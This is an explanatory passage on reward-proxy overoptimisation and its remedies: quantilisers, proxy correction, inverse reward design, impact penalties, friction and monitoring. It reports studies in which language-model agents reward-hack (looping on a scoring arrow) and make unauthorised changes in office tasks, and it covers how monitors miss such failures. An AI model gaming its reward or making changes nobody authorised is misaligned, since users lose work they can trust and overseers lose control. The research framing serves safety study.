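| Early stopping | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal | 10 to 44 per cent of the reward in small tests | A limit that is too low |
| Bounded reward | A reference answer and a sensible scale | Interest in exceptional results | A reward model that ranks answers wrongly |
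| Several reward models | Models with different errors | Training and running each model | Errors that all the models share |

Bounding the reward and averaging several models are the easiest methods to adopt, because neither needs an estimate of the hidden harm or of the angle between proxy and goal, but they also guarantee the least. The quantiliser, the penalty on states and early stopping have stronger guarantees, but each depends on a measurement that compares the proxy with the goal.

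That measurement can require many observations. To be 95 per cent confident that a trusted engineer causes an outage in fewer than 1 in 10,000 changes, an operator would have to watch about 30,000 changes and see no outages. With that evidence, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 should cause an outage in fewer than 1 per cent of its changes. For the same assurance with q = 0.001, the operator would have to watch about 300,000 changes and see no outages.

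## Can a proxy be corrected while the system is running?

A designer who limits optimisation has to choose the limit before the system starts. If the choice is wrong, or conditions change, someone has to notice and change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use their resource model to work out when such corrections are certain to help. Their proof that omitted attributes fall to their minimum assumes that the proxy never changes and that the optimiser can reduce anything the proxy omits. Each of their two remedies drops one of these assumptions.

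### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

The first remedy requires the optimiser to keep every attribute omitted from the proxy at its current level. The proxy gives each state the value it would have with those attributes at those levels, so it is accurate for every state the optimiser can reach. Any change that raises the proxy therefore also advances the goal.

Under this rule, a broadband provider with money to spare could still raise its speed, and buyers would gain. But a provider that already spends its whole budget, with a speed of 2 and reliability of 9.8, could not raise its speed without reducing reliability, so the rule would stop it, even though its buyers would be better off with about 7 of each. The rule prevents all trade-offs with the omitted attributes, including those that would benefit buyers.

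It is also hard to apply, because someone has to know what the omitted attributes are, or at least notice when they change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that there are presumably many such attributes and that nobody has a full list.

### Updating the proxy at intervals

The other remedy lets a person regularly check the state of the world and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because between two of them an optimiser could destroy a huge amount of reliability for a tiny gain in speed. Anyone who wants protection against the worst case therefore has to switch the system off at once.

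Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that raising the proxy also raises the goal if three conditions hold:

- The optimiser wastes nothing. It reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for a measured one.
- At each check, the person builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a little more spending would currently do the most good.
- The system changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks.

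The proof also assumes diminishing returns. The example of a provider that spends its whole budget and uses speed as its proxy shows why the pace matters:

| Speed at the check | Reliability | Value to the buyer | Rise in speed before buyers are worse off than at the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| 7 | 7.14 | 14.14 | 0.14 |

People have to check a system more often as it gets closer to the best result. Suppose speed rises by 4 between checks. In the first interval it rises from 2 to 6, and buyers gain. In the second it rises from 6 to 10, reliability falls to zero, and the value drops from 14 to 10 before anyone can change the proxy.

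All three conditions are hard to meet. Real systems waste resources. On Jim Gettys's overloaded internet connection, for example, the sender kept adding to the queue, which made the delay far worse without increasing throughput.

To choose the right attributes, the person must know how much each one currently matters and be able to measure those that matter most. In the model, the person sees the whole state at every check, and their only limitation is that they cannot put all of it into one proxy. In practice, designers often leave an attribute out because they cannot measure it. The designers of the imaginary recommender system omitted community well-being for this reason, and they would be unable to add it to the proxy when it became the most urgent attribute.

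To correct a proxy while the system is running, a person needs the system to run slowly enough for them to react, and many systems are much faster. Some harm also appears late or outlasts the correction. In the 2023 experiment on X, people who had used the ranked feed kept following the accounts it had led them to after the researchers turned the ranking off. The system must also not obstruct the person's attempts to change the proxy.

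Neither remedy guarantees more than some improvement, but together they lead to the best possible state. At each check, the person puts the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the optimiser holds everything else fixed. Here is how this could work for the recommender system, where the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100:

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
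|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8.1 | 17.1 |
| After trading well-being for revenue | 5.7 | 3 | 5 | 5.7 | 19.5 |
| After trading well-being for quality | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5 | 4.6 | 19.9 |
| After trading revenue for quality | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5 | 4.6 | 20.0 |

Three corrections bring the total almost to 20, the best possible. But this method has the requirements of both remedies, including a measure of well-being.

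### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A system could need fewer corrections if it allowed for mistakes in its own objective. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the goal, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. The robot considers many possible goals and asks how well each would explain her choice. The model assumes that

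probability of choosing this reward, given a goal ∝ exp(β × value, by that goal, of the behaviour the reward produces on the test maps)

where β is larger for a more skilful designer and ∝ means "in proportion to". Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each goal. A goal that favours walking on grass becomes unlikely, because Alice's reward would serve it badly. Goals that differ only in the value of lava remain equally likely, because there was no lava on her maps and they all fit her choice equally well. The robot is therefore confident about grass and uncertain about lava.

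This uncertainty has no effect if the robot maximises the expected reward. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1, a direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes 9 steps and avoids the lava. If lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10, with an average of 0, the direct route has the higher expected reward, at −5 against −9. A cautious robot compares the worst cases. The direct route could be worth as little as −15, while the detour is always worth −9, so the robot takes the detour.

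Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training maps had no lava, but 5 per cent of the squares in the test maps did. When the robot could identify each terrain directly, the method reliably kept it off the lava. The method also helped against a form of reward hacking. In training, two sensors had always given matching readings, but in the test, lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The robot went to the real target, where the readings matched.

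In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, and nothing in its design distinguished lava from other terrain. The method still worked well when Alice's reward was a simple function of those numbers. It did much worse when software classified every square as dirt, grass or target and Alice's reward used those labels. Her reward was then no longer a simple function of the numbers, so the robot had to both find a simple function that led to the same behaviour and work out how uncertain to be.

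The method's main failing is that it makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question, which would turn a single inference into a series of corrections. The method also works only if the true goal, or something close to it, is among those the robot considers. Finally, it models the designer's mistakes as random, but a designer may make the same kind of mistake every time.

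Chatbot users face Alice's problem whenever they write a prompt. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as an incomplete version of what the user intends, since it leaves out constraints the user takes for granted and options the user has already rejected. A language model might fill some of these gaps from general knowledge, without formally inferring the user's goals.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports mixed evidence on whether a proxy can be corrected while the system is running. The researchers converted small grid-world tasks into text and gave them to language models without stating the goal. In one task, an agent earns points for stepping on arrows around a track, and a hidden score measures whether it completes laps. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it was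 going back and forth. One version of the Qwen3 model had a hidden score of −9, which rose to 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps. Another version, which reasons at length before acting, scored 48 without being told.

Stating the goal therefore helped a lot, but less than using the other model. The researchers also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The training widened the gap between the visible and hidden scores, because the models settled on a strategy that earned a high visible reward before trying safer ones. None of this tests inverse reward design itself, which would require a model to work out several possible goals and plan for the worst case.

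### Penalising side effects

*Impact penalties* are a rough way to hold the omitted attributes fixed when nobody has a list of them. One kind, *relative reachability*, penalises actions that make other states of the world harder to reach. Another, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. An action that greatly changes the agent's ability to achieve many different goals has probably also affected something people care about.

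AUP compares each action with a baseline, usually doing nothing:

score = reward − λ × (total change in attainable value) / (total attainable value after doing nothing)

Suppose an agent maintains a router and has three extra goals, one of which is to restore yesterday's settings. If it does nothing, it could later score 8 on each goal. If it overwrites the settings, it could score 8, 2 and 3, a total change of 11 from doing nothing. If it saves a copy first, it could score 8, 7 and 7, a total change of 2. Overwriting earns a reward of 10, and saving a copy first earns 9 because it takes longer.

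| Penalty weight (λ) | Overwrite | Save a copy, then overwrite | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 200 | −81.7 | −7.7 | 0 |

With a weight of 2, the agent does the damage; with 10, it saves a copy; and with 200, it does nothing. AUP counts gains as well as losses so that the agent has no reason to build up or protect particular abilities, but it therefore also penalises improvements.

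Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proposed AUP, tested it in small grid worlds. Even with randomly generated extra goals, it stopped an agent from pushing a box into a corner, where nobody could get it out. But according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), impact measures have largely been confined to simple environments because they require observing the state of the world, and agents now work in places that nobody can observe in full.

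Current models do need something like this. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models on a version of the box task, and all four scored 6 to 10 points lower on the hidden measure than on the visible one, out of about 45. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to 11 leading models and checked whether they changed anything the user had not authorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous instructions made these changes more likely, but they still occurred in 8.4 per cent of cases on average when the instructions were clear.

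Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language models. They replace the extra goals with scores from other models, called overseers, so nobody has to calculate what the agent could achieve in future. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a safe baseline action. The method also adjusts the penalty weight after every step:

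new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target loss rate)

With η at 0.1 and a target of 10 per cent, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. The weight is steady when there is one violation for every nine clean steps, which is the target rate.

They tested this on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. A Claude Sonnet model played, and five smaller Claude Haiku models acted as overseers. These are the results from ten runs of 100 steps in one game:

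| Setting | Steps with avoidable violations | Average game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0 per cent | 35.0 |
| Target of 5 per cent | 6.2 per cent | 39.5 |
| Target of 10 per cent | 10.9 per cent | 49.0 |
| Target of 15 per cent | 12.7 per cent | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5 per cent | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths with no visible reduction in reward, while the strictest reduced the reward by more than a quarter. Overman and Bayati also prove that the average loss can exceed the target by at most an allowance that shrinks over time. This allowance can be large early on. If a weight of 0.8 is enough to make the agent always choose the baseline, a target of 5 per cent guarantees only that the average loss will be at most 14 per cent after 100 steps and 5.9 per cent after 1,000. Late reports of harm increase the allowance further.

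The guarantee requires someone to observe the harm after each step, so it does not protect values that nobody measures. In the game, a Sonnet model labelled the violations, and the same labels identified the safest action. If the overseers give a harmful action exactly the same score as the baseline, no penalty weight will prevent it. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, where even one failure is unacceptable, because it controls a long-run rate.

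### Slowness and friction

If people need time to correct a system, designers could slow it down. Lars Hallnäs and Johan Redström proposed *slow technology* in 2001, arguing that some devices should encourage reflection instead of efficiency. *Environmental Slow AI* (Utz, 2026) applies the idea to systems that generate text and images. It proposes pauses before resource-intensive operations and prompts to revise a request instead of regenerating the answer, but it is a position paper and does not measure their effects. *Positive friction*, a related idea from interface design, uses small, deliberate obstacles to interrupt people who are acting automatically.

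In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began to answer. Everyone used GPT-4o, for writing tasks or for advice. Average ratings for thoughtfulness, on a scale of 1 to 7, were 5.76 at 2 seconds, 6.09 at 9 and 6.11 at 20. Ratings for usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9. The delay did not measurably change how many prompts people wrote or how often they copied the answers.

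Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five, all with the 9-second wait, said they used the time productively, for example to plan their next question. About 14 per cent suspected a technical fault and 7 per cent found the wait frustrating or disruptive. Both reactions were more common with longer waits.

The delay added nothing to the answers, so users were probably wrong to rate them higher. A company that optimised its chatbot for ratings of thoughtfulness could raise them by making people wait. The experiment did not measure whether users made better decisions, and it gives little reason to think that a pause alone makes people check an answer.

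Stronger friction may make users reflect more, but it may also frustrate them. *8bit-GPT* (Sheta, 2025) put a chatbot on a simulated 1990s Macintosh with a small screen, long lags and a single line for input. Some of the 15 participants said they thought harder about their wording or about their dependence on technology. Others were frustrated or lost interest, and the average usability score was 57 out of 100. The study had no comparison group, and each person used the system for only five to ten minutes.

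Social media companies have tried friction on a far larger scale. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped people from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times, and reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70 per cent. The limit slowed useful warnings as well as rumours. That October, before the American election, Twitter began to prompt users to add a comment when they shared a tweet. Twitter reported that sharing fell by 20 per cent, but 45 per cent of the added comments were single-word affirmations, so many users had complied without the reflection the prompt was meant to encourage. It withdrew the prompt in December. Neither company's figures show whether people believed fewer false claims.

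*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) reports a laboratory study in which people who had chosen to share false posts saw a prompt and then chose again. Between 66 and 78 per cent still chose to share, depending on the prompt. Some of the others might have changed their minds without a prompt, since the analysis included only people who had said yes the first time. The study also measured intentions, which may differ from what people do on a real platform.

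Reducing the spread of bad posts can have unwanted side effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models short videos that warn people about manipulative posts. In the model, users share less and give their remaining attention to fewer accounts. These effects follow from the model's assumptions, but a platform could check for them in its own data.

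Too much friction also fails. Tan and colleagues describe a study of text with coloured highlights that marked uncertain or disputed claims. Readers kept skimming when there were too few highlights and found the text a burden when there were too many. Where the friction occurs matters too. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition*, made cards to help designers of AI products think about possible harms. Designers liked the content of the first version but found it awkward to adopt because it was on a separate website, so the researchers moved it into a program designers already used.

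This kind of friction differs from the slowness in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee, which limits how much the world changes between two checks. A chatbot that waits 20 seconds before each answer can still reach millions of people before anyone reviews its effects. Stock exchanges' attempts to delay orders had mixed results, and they show that the effect of a delay also depends on who can act during it. Releasing a new ranking to 1 per cent of users for a month would be more useful for correction, because it directly limits how much can change before the next check.

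### Noticing that proxy and goal are separating

When the goal is too expensive to measure every time, a developer can pay reviewers to judge a small random sample carefully. The developer can then compare the results with the proxy over time. The sample must be large enough to reveal a problem. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of good answers from 80 to 70 per cent, reviewers need to judge about 300 answers before the change and 300 after it. Detecting a fall to 75 per cent with the same probability takes about 1,100 answers each time.

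A random sample can miss the most important cases, because overoptimisation often begins among the outputs with the highest proxy scores. A random sample of 300 contains only about three outputs from the top 1 per cent. It makes sense to review extra outputs from that group and report the results separately.

Sahoo and Shenk tried several warning signs while they trained a model to sound like a lawyer. One was the correlation between the reward and correct answers over a moving window of 128 outputs. They expected it to be near 1 in a healthy system, and by the end of training it was −0.02. But a falling correlation can be a false alarm, because with normally distributed errors it falls even while stricter selection is improving the results. A clearer warning is that the proxy keeps rising while the average value of the goal does not.

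Their *regret gap* measures this more directly:

regret gap = gain in proxy − α × gain in true score

Here α is the number of points the proxy gained for each point of true score early in training. If α is 2 and the true score has since risen by 1, the expected rise in the proxy is 2. If the proxy has actually risen by 3, the gap is 1. In their run, the gap ended at about 1.1.

The calculation assumes that proxy and goal rise together for the first 10 per cent of training. In this run, however, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, within that period. A developer who uses early training as the baseline for healthy behaviour may therefore be calibrating the alarm on a system that is already failing.

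Another of Sahoo and Shenk's measures scored how lawyerly an answer looked, mostly by its length, which the reward also encouraged. The model's answers soon reached almost the highest possible score, so the measure could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a monitor must not share features with the proxy. Their evidence is one training run of one model, but a monitor built from the same features as the proxy is bound to have some of the same blind spots.

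Simple counts that don't require a lawyer would have caught the problem. The share of responses that answered in the required form collapsed, and the average response length nearly doubled. Such counts can show that something has changed, though not always whether it matters. Like any held-out measure, they stop being independent once developers use them for training.

Even a direct measure of the goal can give false reassurance. One of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks tests whether an agent lets people interrupt it. The Qwen3 model that reasons at length got close to the highest hidden score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. It might behave quite differently if it understood what the square did.

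Monitoring also takes time, which limits how fast a system can safely change. If reviewers can judge 20 answers a day, a sample of 300 takes 15 days. A developer who updates the system daily will have made 15 more changes by the time the reviewers finish.
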